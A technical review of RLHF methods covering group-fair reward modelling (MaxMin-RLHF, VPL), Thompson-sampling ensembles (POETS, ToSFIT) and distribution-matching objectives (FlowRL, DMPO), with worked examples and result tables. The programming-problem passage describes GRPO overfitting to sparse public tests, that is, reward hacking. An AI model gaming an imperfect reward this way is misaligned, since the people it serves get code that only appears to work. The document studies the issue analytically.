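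The literature review by Dong and colleagues describes two recent results that are more favourable to pooled training. Xiao and coauthors showed in 2025 that pooled training respects majority preferences if only one person labels each pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can enforce the same property. Neither result helps the 40% with r2, because the majority prefers A to both alternatives.

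### The impossibility result

Chakraborty and colleagues ask how much a group loses when the trainer uses one pooled reward model. Each group u makes up a share η(u) of the population and has its own probabilities of preferring one answer to another. They define the diversity of two groups as the total variation distance between these probabilities. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between the groups' chances of choosing a given answer.

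Let J_u be the KL-regularised objective with group u's own reward function. The alignment gap is J_u of the best policy for the group minus J_u of the policy trained on the pooled reward. The theorem gives a lower bound:

alignment gap ≥ K · ε · (1 − η(u))

K is a positive constant that depends on β and the reward model's features. With two groups, ε is the diversity between them. With more than two, ε is the diversity between u and some group j, minus the largest diversity between j and any group other than u, and the theorem applies when this difference is positive. The bound is therefore higher for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

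The proof has three steps. A single reward model fitted to unlimited data reproduces the population's average choice probabilities, which differ from group u's by at least ε(1 − η(u)). Choice probabilities change only gradually with the reward model's parameters, so the pooled parameters must also be some distance from the group's. Different parameters lead to different optimal policies, and moving away from the group's optimum lowers J_u.

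These steps assume that rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, that every answer has at least some minimum probability, and that one reward function can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities. A cycle in the pooled preferences violates the last assumption, and so do most mixtures of groups that each follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proof also has a slip at the end, where the loss depends on the squared distance between parameters but the final bound contains ε(1 − η(u)) unsquared. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

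"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which is about a reward function fitted to pooled comparisons. Other single reward functions can yield a compromise. With an equal-weight average of r1 and r2, for example, PPO would choose C. The max-min policy still gives people with r2 less than they could get, because C gives them a reward of 0.55 and a policy of their own could give them 1. Any policy that treats both groups the same will give at least one of them less than its own policy could.

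### Finding the groups and serving the worst-off

Trainers rarely know which annotators belong together. Chakraborty and colleagues find out with a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the groups and refitting the reward models:

1. The trainer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, the trainer multiplies together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's recorded choices. The annotator joins the group whose model gives the highest product.
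3. The trainer refits each reward model to the comparisons from its current members, and repeats step 2 until the groups settle.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The products are 0.34 and 0.09, so the annotator joins the first model's group. The procedure needs several comparisons from each person and a record of who made them.

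The policy then maximises

min_u E_π[ r_u(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In each round, MaxMin-RLHF estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, then runs a PPO update on the reward model of the group whose estimate is lowest, regardless of its size. The objective is the same as PG-BROIL's at λ = 0 when the tail's probability is no larger than the smallest group's share of the population, and the updates can likewise switch back and forth between groups.

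In the running example, the max-min policy without a KL penalty always gives C, which is worth 0.55 to both groups. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it gives A and B 27% of the time each and C 45%, for an expected reward of about 0.52 for each group. The same policy is the reward-tilted distribution for the equal-weight average of r1 and r2. In general, with a KL penalty, the max-min policy is the optimum for some fixed weighting of the groups' rewards. PPO on that weighted average would find this policy, but the trainer does not know the weights in advance.

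### Worst case over policies, worst case over answers

Now lower C's reward to 0.45 for everyone.

| Policy | Expected reward under r1 | Expected reward under r2 | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A or B with equal chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The max-min policy now chooses A or B with equal probability, as PG-BROIL does at λ = 0. A trainer who instead scores each answer by its minimum reward, as in the minimum rule for ensembles, gets 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.45 for C, and still picks C.

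The difference comes from the order of averaging and taking the minimum. For any policy,

min_u E_π[ r_u(y) ] ≥ E_π[ min_u r_u(y) ]

On the left, good answers can make up for bad ones within each group before the trainer looks for the worst-off group. On the right, each answer gets the lowest reward that any group gives it. The three groups in the cycle show the same effect. If each group gives its favourite answer 1, its second choice 0.5 and its last choice 0, always giving the same answer leaves one group with 0, while an equal mixture of the three gives each group 0.5 on average.

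The coin toss gives everyone the same chance of an ideal answer and the same chance of a worthless one. Max-min over policies can also offset a group's low reward on some prompts with high reward on others, because MaxMin-RLHF averages reward over prompts as well as answers. Even without randomness, the policy could suit one group on medical questions and the other on legal questions, and both averages would look acceptable. If every answer has to be tolerable to everyone, taking the minimum across groups for each answer is the better rule.

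### Results for majorities and minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews for a population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but left them long. The max-min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy test because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

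The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the annotators. In one population, some annotators wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the others wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand. A single reward model fitted the minority worse as its share of the annotators shrank:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
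|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority was only twice the size of the minority, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. When the groups were the same size, expectation-maximisation assigned every annotator to the right group after four iterations.

The final test measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy's answer over the original model's. Each cell lists the two groups' win rates in the order named, and the second group is the minority at 10:1.

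| Groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Compared with the 10:1 model, MaxMin-RLHF gained 10 to 15 points for the minority and lost nothing for the majority. Much of that gain may come from more balanced data, because the paper describes learning the groups only from an even split. Against a single reward model trained on the same even split, the gains were 1 to 2 points for the group named first and 2 to 8 for the other. The test used 50 prompts, so a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points if each prompt counts once. The evidence that a single reward model neglects minorities is much stronger than the evidence that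 the max-min objective improves on balanced data.

### Who counts as worst-off

The objective does not depend on group sizes, so a tiny group can decide the outcome. If only 1% of users had r2, the max-min policy would still give C. Those users would gain 0.55 each, the other 99% would lose 0.45 each, and the mean reward would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But their example of college applicants shows that a minority may have the most at stake.

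One compromise is to apply CVaR to people and maximise the average reward of the worst-off 10%. If 1% of users have r2, A scores 0.9 on this measure and beats C, but if 40% have r2, C still wins. The trainer still has to choose the percentage. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that a training objective cannot settle such questions by itself, and that the formal conditions used in voting theory at least make the assumptions explicit.

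The result also depends on how the trainer divides annotators into groups. If there are too few reward models, two groups have to share one, and the smaller group's preferences may again be lost in the average. If there are too many, a few careless annotators may get their own, which max-min treats as equal to any other. Annotators who understand the system may also misreport their preferences to influence it. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design a charge that makes honest reporting an annotator's best strategy. This assumes that annotators care about how close the combined opinion is to their own and how much they are charged.

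Making rewards comparable across groups is, if anything, a harder problem for max-min than for the mean. As with PG-BROIL, adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which group looks worst off. If the reward model for r1 scored every answer 0.5 lower, the max-min policy would give A and C half the time each. The true expected reward would then be 0.775 for people with r1 and 0.275 for people with r2. The published algorithm does not correct for such constants.

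Doubling r2 made the mean favour B, but it moves the max-min policy toward A, because people with r2 now look better off. The policy then gives A 35% of the time. Baseline regret, with the reference policy as the baseline, would remove the constants but not the difference in units.

### Inferring the user's preferences

A system that can tell users apart doesn't need a compromise, because it can give each person their favourite answer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, learn to do this from a few comparisons per user. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), uses an encoder network that reads one person's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution q over a vector z, which summarises that person's preferences. A reward model r(y, z) then scores an answer y for a user with that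 z. Training maximises

E_(z∼q)[ log σ( r(y₁, z) − r(y₂, z) ) ] − KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

where y₁ is the answer the person preferred to y₂ and p(z) is a fixed prior distribution. The left-hand term is higher when z helps predict the person's choices, and the KL term limits how much information z carries. The policy also takes z as an input, and the trainer draws many values of z from the prior so that the policy learns to serve different kinds of user. A new user labels a few pairs, and the encoder supplies the z that the policy needs.

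Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for all of them. They therefore replace an answer's reward with the probability that the user prefers it to another answer drawn at random, which is a Borda count for a single person. In the noise-free example, the probabilities for anyone with r1 are 0.83 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.17 for B. Averaging these probabilities over the population gives exactly the Borda counts of pooled comparisons, so the rescaling makes people comparable by discarding how strongly they feel. This does less harm in a personalised system, which never has to trade one user's reward against another's.

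The language-model tests measured how well GPT-2-based reward models predicted the choices of simulated users:

| Simulated users | One pooled reward model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types who disagree about pets | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two types, valuing helpfulness or honesty | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four types, each valuing a different quality | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The pooled model scored low partly because these tests left out pairs on which all the users agreed. VPL's accuracy dropped considerably when the number of user types rose from two to four. In a separate test, VPL still predicted choices better than the other methods when a quarter of a new user's labels were wrong. When half were wrong, the labels carried no information, and VPL did about as well as the pooled model.

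Poddar and colleagues trained policies only in simulated mazes and robot tasks, using an algorithm for fixed datasets instead of PPO. Policies trained with VPL succeeded more often than those trained with pooled reward models or DPL, and asking about the most informative pairs halved the number of labels VPL needed. The language-model version relies on each new user answering two to eight questions from a fixed survey. Poddar and colleagues hope later versions will infer preferences from ordinary conversation.

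Because each person provides little data, Park and colleagues use the same learned features for everyone. Each user has a separate vector of weights on those features, or shares one with a cluster of similar users. Larger clusters give each reward model more data but ignore more of the differences between users. When many people have to share one answer, such as a public notice, personalisation cannot help, and the trainer still needs a rule for weighing their preferences.

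## POETS: a separate policy for each sampled reward function

VPL can tailor its answers to a user only after that user has labelled a few comparisons. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, can start without any. It draws one reward function from the current belief, acts as if that function were true, and updates the belief using the result. *POETS* (Policy Ensembles for Thompson Sampling; Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) applies this to large language models. It trains several policies, each representing a different reward function, and picks one at random for each answer.

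### Sampling before optimising

Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, illustrate it with an agent that has tried two actions 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third action five times, with two successes. If the agent always picks the action with the highest estimated success rate, it will stay with the first and is unlikely ever to learn whether the third is better. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability, given the evidence, that it is the best one. Here those probabilities are about 82%, 0% and 18%, so the agent keeps testing the third action but almost never tries the second.

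The KL-regularised version draws a reward function and then follows the reward-tilted distribution for it. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, this gives:

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum for r1 | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Optimum for r2 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.40 |
| Posterior sampling | 59% | 40% | 1% | 0.52 |
| Optimum for the mean reward function | 57% | 8% | 35% | 0.57 |

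Posterior sampling hardly ever gives C, because C is not the best answer under either function. It gives A and B roughly in proportion to the probabilities that r1 and r2 are true, so the policy still reflects the disagreement between the functions.

PPO with a randomly drawn reward function for each rollout does not have this effect, because a single policy learns from all the draws. In posterior sampling, the drawn reward function also determines which policy acts.

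### The link to the optimistic reward

The optimistic effective reward from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also led to 59% A, 40% B and 1% C. A line of algebra explains why. Let π_i be the optimal policy for R_i and Z_i its normalising constant, so that π_ref(y) exp(R_i(y)/β) = Z_i π_i(y). Averaging both sides over the reward functions gives

π_ref(y) E[ exp(R(y)/β) ] = Σ_i p_i Z_i π_i(y)

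The left-hand side is the optimistic policy before normalisation. The optimistic policy is therefore a mixture of the separate optima with weights proportional to p_i Z_i, whereas posterior sampling uses the weights p_i. In the example, Z_1 and Z_2 are equal because r1 and r2 contain the same three rewards in a different order, so the optimistic policy is the same as the posterior sampling policy.

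Adding a constant c to r2 breaks the match because it multiplies Z_2 by exp(c/β) but leaves π_2 unchanged. With c = 0.1, the optimistic policy shifts to 35% A, 64% B and 1% C, while posterior sampling doesn't change. Doubling r2 makes the optimistic policy give B almost every time, but posterior sampling still gives A 59% of the time and B 40%.

β log Z_i is the highest value the KL-regularised objective can reach under R_i, so the optimistic policy gives extra weight to reward functions under which it could do well, whether or not there is evidence for them. Posterior sampling is the safer choice for rewards learned from comparisons, because comparisons leave the constants undetermined.

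### How a branch comes to stand for a reward function

POETS does not train a reward model. It relies on the fact that the formula for the reward-tilted distribution can be solved for the reward:

r_π(y) = β ( log π(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z )

This is the implicit reward of a policy, the reward function for which the policy would be optimal. With β = 1, if the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the trained policy gives them 73% and 27%, their implicit rewards differ by 1.

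Training fits the implicit rewards to the observed scores. For each answer, the loss is the squared difference between r(y) and r_π(y), after subtracting each one's group average. The subtraction removes log Z, which is the same for every answer and impractical to compute. Menet and colleagues prove that, for answers sampled from the current policy, the average gradient of this loss is the GRPO gradient up to scaling, with the KL penalty included in the reward. Ordinary GRPO therefore fits one implicit reward function, while POETS fits several, each to a different version of the data.

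1. The trainer samples a group of answers, using a randomly chosen policy for each, and scores them.
2. For every policy, each answer gets a random whole-number weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The weight is 0 about 37% of the time, 1 about 37% of the time, and otherwise 2 or more.
3. Each policy takes a GRPO step on the weighted answers. The trainer can also replay recent groups, with the weights they had before.

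The random weights imitate bootstrapping, a statistical method that refits a model to resampled data to see how much the result varies. After training, the policies should agree on answers that the data cover well and differ on others.

Sixteen separate language models would require too much compute and memory, so the policies share a trunk, which contains nearly all the parameters. Each policy has its own branch, a small trainable correction to the final layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, going from one branch to 16 increased running time by 7.7% and peak memory by 16.8%. The branches need a higher learning rate than the trunk, or they stay too similar to one another.

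### What the theorem covers

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so choosing a branch at random always amounts to drawing a reward function and following its optimal policy. This approximates Thompson sampling only if the branches' implicit rewards are distributed like the posterior over reward functions.

As evidence, Menet and colleagues compare the variance between branches with the squared error of their average prediction on three molecule-design tasks. The correlations were between 0.47 and 0.50, against a maximum of 0.58 for perfectly calibrated Gaussian predictions. But the correlation would be the same if every variance were ten times too small, so it can't be used to check whether the variances are the right size. The tests also used 64 branches on a small model with a frozen trunk, so they are weak evidence about the 16-branch version with 8 billion parameters.

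The branches also start out identical, which as a belief would mean complete certainty before any data arrives. The ensemble is small, too. Even if its 16 branches were exact draws from the posterior, a reward function with a probability of 1% would be missing 85% of the time. When rewards are linear in d features, *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) matches the regret of exact Thompson sampling over T rounds with an ensemble whose size is proportional to d log T. In the POETS experiments, however, performance hardly improved beyond eight branches.

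The theorem is about exact KL-regularised Thompson sampling. It assumes that the true rewards come from a known Gaussian prior with standard deviations of at most 1, that scores have independent Gaussian noise, and that each round draws from the exact posterior and follows the exact optimum. Regret is the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective J minus the value of the policy used. Its expected total over T rounds is at most

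ζ √( C T γ_T ), with ζ = 1 + √( 2 log(2N) + 2 )

where N is the number of possible answers, C depends on the noise, and γ_T is the most that T observations can reveal about the rewards. For rewards linear in d features, γ_T grows like d log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The proof uses the fact that, given the data so far, the true reward function and the sampled one have the same distribution. The best policy for the true function therefore has the same expected value under that function as the sampled policy has under the sampled function. The regret becomes the difference between the sampled policy's values under the two functions. Since the policy is the same in both, the KL penalties cancel, leaving only the difference in reward on the answers it gives. That difference is large only for answers whose reward is still uncertain, and giving those answers reduces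 the uncertainty.

For a language model with 150,000 tokens to choose from and answers of 512 tokens, ζ is about 111, which is not negligible. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not a guarantee for POETS, whose branches only approximate the posterior. They also use the theorem to explain why GRPO overfits, but an upper bound on one method's regret does not show that another method does worse.

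### ToSFIT: one policy for the whole belief

The same research group had already tried a single policy. Menet, Terzić and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, introduced ToSFIT, which trains a language model to give each answer with the probability that it is the best one. It needs an explicit reward model, a Gaussian process, that provides a mean μ(y) and a standard deviation s(y) for any answer. The policy then maximises

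E_π[ μ(y) + s(y) √( −2 log π(y) ) ]

The second term is a bonus for answers whose reward is uncertain, and it is larger for answers the policy rarely gives. An answer with probability 1% gets a bonus of about 3 standard deviations, and one with probability 50% gets about 1.2. As evidence comes in and s(y) shrinks, the objective approaches the mean reward.

In the running example, A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.49, and C has a standard deviation of zero. The optimal policy chooses A 57% of the time, B 43% and C never, which is close to their exact probabilities of being best (60%, 40% and 0%). You can no longer tell from the policy which reward function an answer came from, whereas POETS keeps a separate branch for each one.

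ToSFIT's regret bound is more realistic in that it includes a term for how far the trained policy falls short of the objective's optimum, but it still assumes that the Gaussian process describes the rewards correctly. In the experiments, a high learning rate helped at first but later made the model lose what it had learned in pretraining and stop improving.

### Experiments

The POETS experiments compare both methods with GRPO and with EvoSearch, which uses a language model to combine and vary earlier candidates. In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote programs for quantum circuits, and the reward was higher for circuits that produced a low-energy state. The table gives the best reward found so far, averaged over 25 runs.

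| Method | 500 evaluations | 2,000 evaluations | 8,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.11 | 10.16 | 10.31 |
| EvoSearch | 10.95 | 11.07 | 11.37 |
| ToSFIT | 10.50 | 11.04 | 11.58 |
| POETS with replay | 10.45 | 11.15 | 11.52 |
| Evolution strategy, no language model | 10.10 | 11.54 | 12.93 |

POETS roughly matched ToSFIT, even though the true reward was exactly linear in the features ToSFIT's reward model used. Both did much better than GRPO, but a simple evolution strategy with hand-designed mutations beat all three from 2,000 evaluations onward.

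That strategy did worse on a search for stable proteins, where it reached 72.3 after 4,000 evaluations. POETS reached 82.3, or 92.1 with replay, using a protein model with 0.7 billion parameters. EvoSearch reached 26.9 with a general model of 8 billion parameters and 95.8 with one of 284 billion parameters.

A comparison with GRPO on 175 programming problems is the best check of the ensemble itself, because GRPO had the same trunk, an equivalent branch and the same choice of learning rates. The reward was the share of public tests that a program passed, with fewer than three public tests per problem on average. GRPO overfitted to these tests, while the gains from POETS carried over to about 37 private tests per problem. The public tests are an imperfect reward, so this is some evidence that POETS reduces reward hacking. But POETS can't correct for a faulty test, because every branch learns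 from the same scores. Menet and colleagues say that the method does not address misspecified rewards.

### Learning from comparisons

In these experiments, a program could score any answer. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) studies the case where the only feedback is people's comparisons of behaviour. In each round, the algorithm draws from the posterior a function that predicts the return of every action, then follows the policy that is best under that function. A person chooses between the resulting episode and one from the previous round's policy, and the algorithm uses the choice to update the posterior.

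Total regret provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, provided the class of candidate functions is rich enough and not too complex. There are no experiments, and computing the posterior is the bottleneck.

The bound is also proportional to a constant κ, which must be at least 1 divided by the lowest slope of the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. Feng and Fu give κ = 2 for the Bradley–Terry model, which appears to be an error. With rewards of up to 1 per step, two 10-step episodes can differ in reward by 10, where the slope is about 0.000045, so κ must be about 22,000. Nearly everyone prefers the better episode when the difference is that large, so the choice gives little information about the size of the gap.

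### When sampling pays

Posterior sampling helps when it produces feedback that the system would otherwise miss and can still use. Suppose C is worth 0.65 under both reward functions, and the model sees its reward after every answer. A policy that maximises the mean reward always gives C and earns 0.65 each time, which never shows which function is true. Posterior sampling gives A or B first, for an average of 0.52. That reward shows which function is true, and every later answer earns 1. After two answers, the expected total is 1.52 with posterior sampling and 1.30 with the mean-reward policy.

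With C at its usual 0.55, sampling has no such advantage, because the policy for the mean starts with A, which reveals just as much and earns 0.60.

A KL penalty also makes deliberate exploration less necessary. At β = 0.1 and with C worth 0.65, the optimal policy for the mean reward still gives A or B 41% of the time, which soon reveals the true function. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that following the current best estimate can be enough. There is also evidence that exploration helps. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. They used uncertainty about the reward to choose informative comparisons, but they also updated the models as labels arrived and changed the training signal, so exploration accounts for only part of the gain.

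Sampling has no such benefit for a final policy that will get no more feedback, and always giving A earns more. A trainer who has finished exploring with POETS could instead use the average of the branches' implicit rewards. The optimal policy for that average is proportional to the geometric mean of the branch policies, whereas picking a branch at random gives their arithmetic mean. With r1 and r2 weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the normalised geometric mean is the optimal policy for the mean reward function. Sampling from it exactly would be hard for long answers, because the normalisation runs over whole answers rather than single tokens.

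Posterior sampling is also a poor guide to when to ask questions, which matters for a policy that learns to act this way by supervised training. In the earlier example, asking the user which reward function applies earned 0.9 despite the penalty for asking. A system that draws r1 or r2 and treats it as true has no reason to accept that penalty, so it answers immediately and earns 0.52 on average.

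## FlowRL and objectives that match a distribution over answers

POETS varies its answers because its branches represent different reward functions. FlowRL also trains a language model to give varied answers, but it uses only one reward function. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO and GRPO push a model toward one dominant way of solving a problem and neglect other valid ones, a failure called mode collapse. FlowRL trains the model to give each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so that several good answers keep a substantial probability.

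### The trajectory-balance loss

FlowRL's target is the reward-tilted distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The β in Zhu and colleagues' paper equals 1/β in this notation, so their setting of 15 means β = 1/15 here. Computing the constant Z exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so FlowRL trains a small network to predict log Z from the prompt.

The loss comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build objects such as molecules step by step. They treat probability as a flow that divides at each step, and train the policy so that the amount reaching each finished object is proportional to its reward. A text has only one path, since its tokens come in a fixed order, so the condition becomes one equation per answer. Taking logarithms and squaring the mismatch gives the trajectory-balance loss:

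( log Z + log π(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β )²

The loss is zero for every answer only when π equals π*. In the running example with the mean reward function, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, log Z is 5.46. If training starts from the reference policy, the mismatches are:

| Answer | r/β | Mismatch at the start | Probability at zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | −0.54 | 57% |
| B | 4.0 | +1.46 | 8% |
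| C | 5.5 | −0.04 | 35% |

A negative mismatch means that the policy gives the answer too rarely, so the update raises its probability.

### One round of FlowRL

1. The trainer samples eight answers to each prompt, scores them and normalises the scores within the group, as in GRPO.
2. The small network reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs an estimate of log Z.
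3. The trainer computes each answer's mismatch, after dividing the log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Otherwise the log-probability of an 8,000-token answer would be a sum of 8,000 terms, and the gradients could explode.
4. The trainer multiplies the squared mismatch by a clipped probability ratio like PPO's, but for the whole answer, to correct for changes in the policy since it produced the answer.
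5. Gradient descent updates the policy and the small network together.

The correction in step 4 is essential. Without it, average accuracy on maths problems fell from 35.6% to 26.7%.

### Results against PPO and GRPO

Zhu and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on maths problems, and another 7-billion-parameter model on programming. The maths figures are average accuracy over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

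| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | Codeforces rating, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% | 887 |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% | 1,403 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% | 1,314 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% | 1,549 |

The gains were uneven, and FlowRL scored below both PPO and GRPO on AMC 2023 competition problems at both model sizes. GPT-4o-mini gave FlowRL's solutions nearly twice the score for variety that it gave PPO's, but it is less clear that variety produced the gains. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FlowRL beat PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy, but by only 1.8 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. If the benefit came mainly from trying different approaches, FlowRL's lead should be larger when only one attempt has to succeed.

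Two other groups have since compared FlowRL with GRPO, in *DISA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). All the figures are averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Comparison | Model | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32.8% | 33.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.4% | 64.8% |
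| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.5% | 40.2% |

Most of the 15-point gap on Qwen3-4B-Base does not come from the difference between maximising reward and matching a distribution, because GSPO, which maximises reward, reached 62.7% on the same model. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that uses one probability ratio per answer instead of one per token.

### PPO with a KL penalty has the same target

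As the opening section showed, maximising reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), so PPO with a KL penalty already matches a distribution. Korbak and colleagues call this variational inference, which fits a policy to a Bayesian posterior when it is too hard to compute the posterior.

An appendix to *FlowRL* leads to the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues show there that their objective amounts to maximising the expected value of r/β + log π_ref plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are. Entropy is the average of −log π, so the sum equals

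E_π[ r(y) ]/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Multiplying by β gives the objective that trainers have long used PPO to optimise. The contrast between maximising reward and matching a distribution therefore holds only if PPO runs with no KL penalty or a negligible one.

The gradients agree too. If the answers come from the current policy, the average gradient of the trajectory-balance loss is, up to a factor of 2,

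E_π[ ( log Z + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ) ∇log π(y) ]

The average of ∇log π is zero, so log Z is only a baseline and drops out. This leaves the ordinary policy gradient with the KL penalty included in the reward. Menet and colleagues used nearly the same identity to train the branches of POETS with GRPO steps.

Any remaining differences must come from the size of β, the direction of the divergence, how the trainer estimates the gradient, or the use of answers from other policies.

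### How sharp the target is

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues with the title *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), on the other hand, proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. The ratio between two answers at the optimum shows how both claims can be true:

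π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

The ratio is always finite, but it can be very large. At β = 0.01, the target in the running example puts more than 99% of its probability on A, although C's reward is only 0.05 lower. When two answers have the same reward, the exponential is 1, so β has no effect on the ratio. If the reference policy is 99 times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, so is the target.

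*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the expected-return objective, and argues that a KL penalty counteracts the collapse without removing its cause. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward instead of the exponential of its reward. In the example, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 39%, 26% and 35%. But adding 1 to every reward would change them to 35%, 31% and 34%, so the method needs rewards with a meaningful zero, which rewards learned from comparisons do not have.

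FlowRL's target is much sharper than β = 1/15 suggests, because step 3 divides log-probabilities by length. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every answer has L tokens, the policy with zero loss is the reward-tilted distribution with β/L in place of β. For 1,000-token answers, 1/15 becomes 1/15,000. In the running example, the same change would reduce β from 0.1 to 0.0001, and the target would give A practically every time.

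On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, such a target excludes wrong answers almost entirely and keeps the right ones in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. The variety in FlowRL's answers therefore can't come from a soft target that leaves some probability on slightly worse answers. Training usually stops after a few hundred updates, though, so the policy may be far from the target. In GFlowRL's tests, accuracy stayed between 36.4% and 38.2% as 1/β varied from 1 to 15, which is unsurprising if the target is extremely sharp throughout that range.

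Normalising rewards within each group also gives each prompt its own β, as Wang and colleagues point out. The normalised rewards of right and wrong answers differ by 2 if four of eight answers are right, and by about 3 if only one is.

### DMPO and the direction of the divergence

Li and colleagues blame mode collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ target), averages over the policy's own answers, so a policy can ignore a good answer at little cost. Forward KL, KL(target ‖ π), averages over the target's answers, so neglecting any common one is expensive. Suppose the target gives A, B and C 59%, 40% and 1% of the time, as posterior sampling does in the running example, and only two policies are available:

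| Policy (A, B, C) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| One third each | 0.92 | 0.37 |

Reverse KL favours the policy that almost always gives A, and forward KL favours the uniform policy. If the policy could represent the target exactly, both divergences would reach their minimum of zero there. The direction matters when the policy cannot reach the target or training stops early.

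Estimating forward KL directly requires samples from the target, which the trainer does not have. Li and colleagues' method, Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), works inside each group of sampled answers instead. It compares two sets of shares:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α) and q_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

Here α sets how strongly the target favours higher rewards, and ℓ_i is the average log-probability per token of answer i. DMPO adds λ times the mean of (p_i − q_i)² to the GRPO loss, where λ is a weight. Li and colleagues chose squared error because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when the policy gives an answer almost no probability.

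The method was tested on optimisation problems such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares the model's solution with one from a standard heuristic and counts invalid solutions as zero.

| Method | Quality ratio, problems with images | Quality ratio, text only | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4% | 40.1% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 38.9% | not tested | 40.2% |
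| DMPO | 43.1% | 43.9% | 44.5% |

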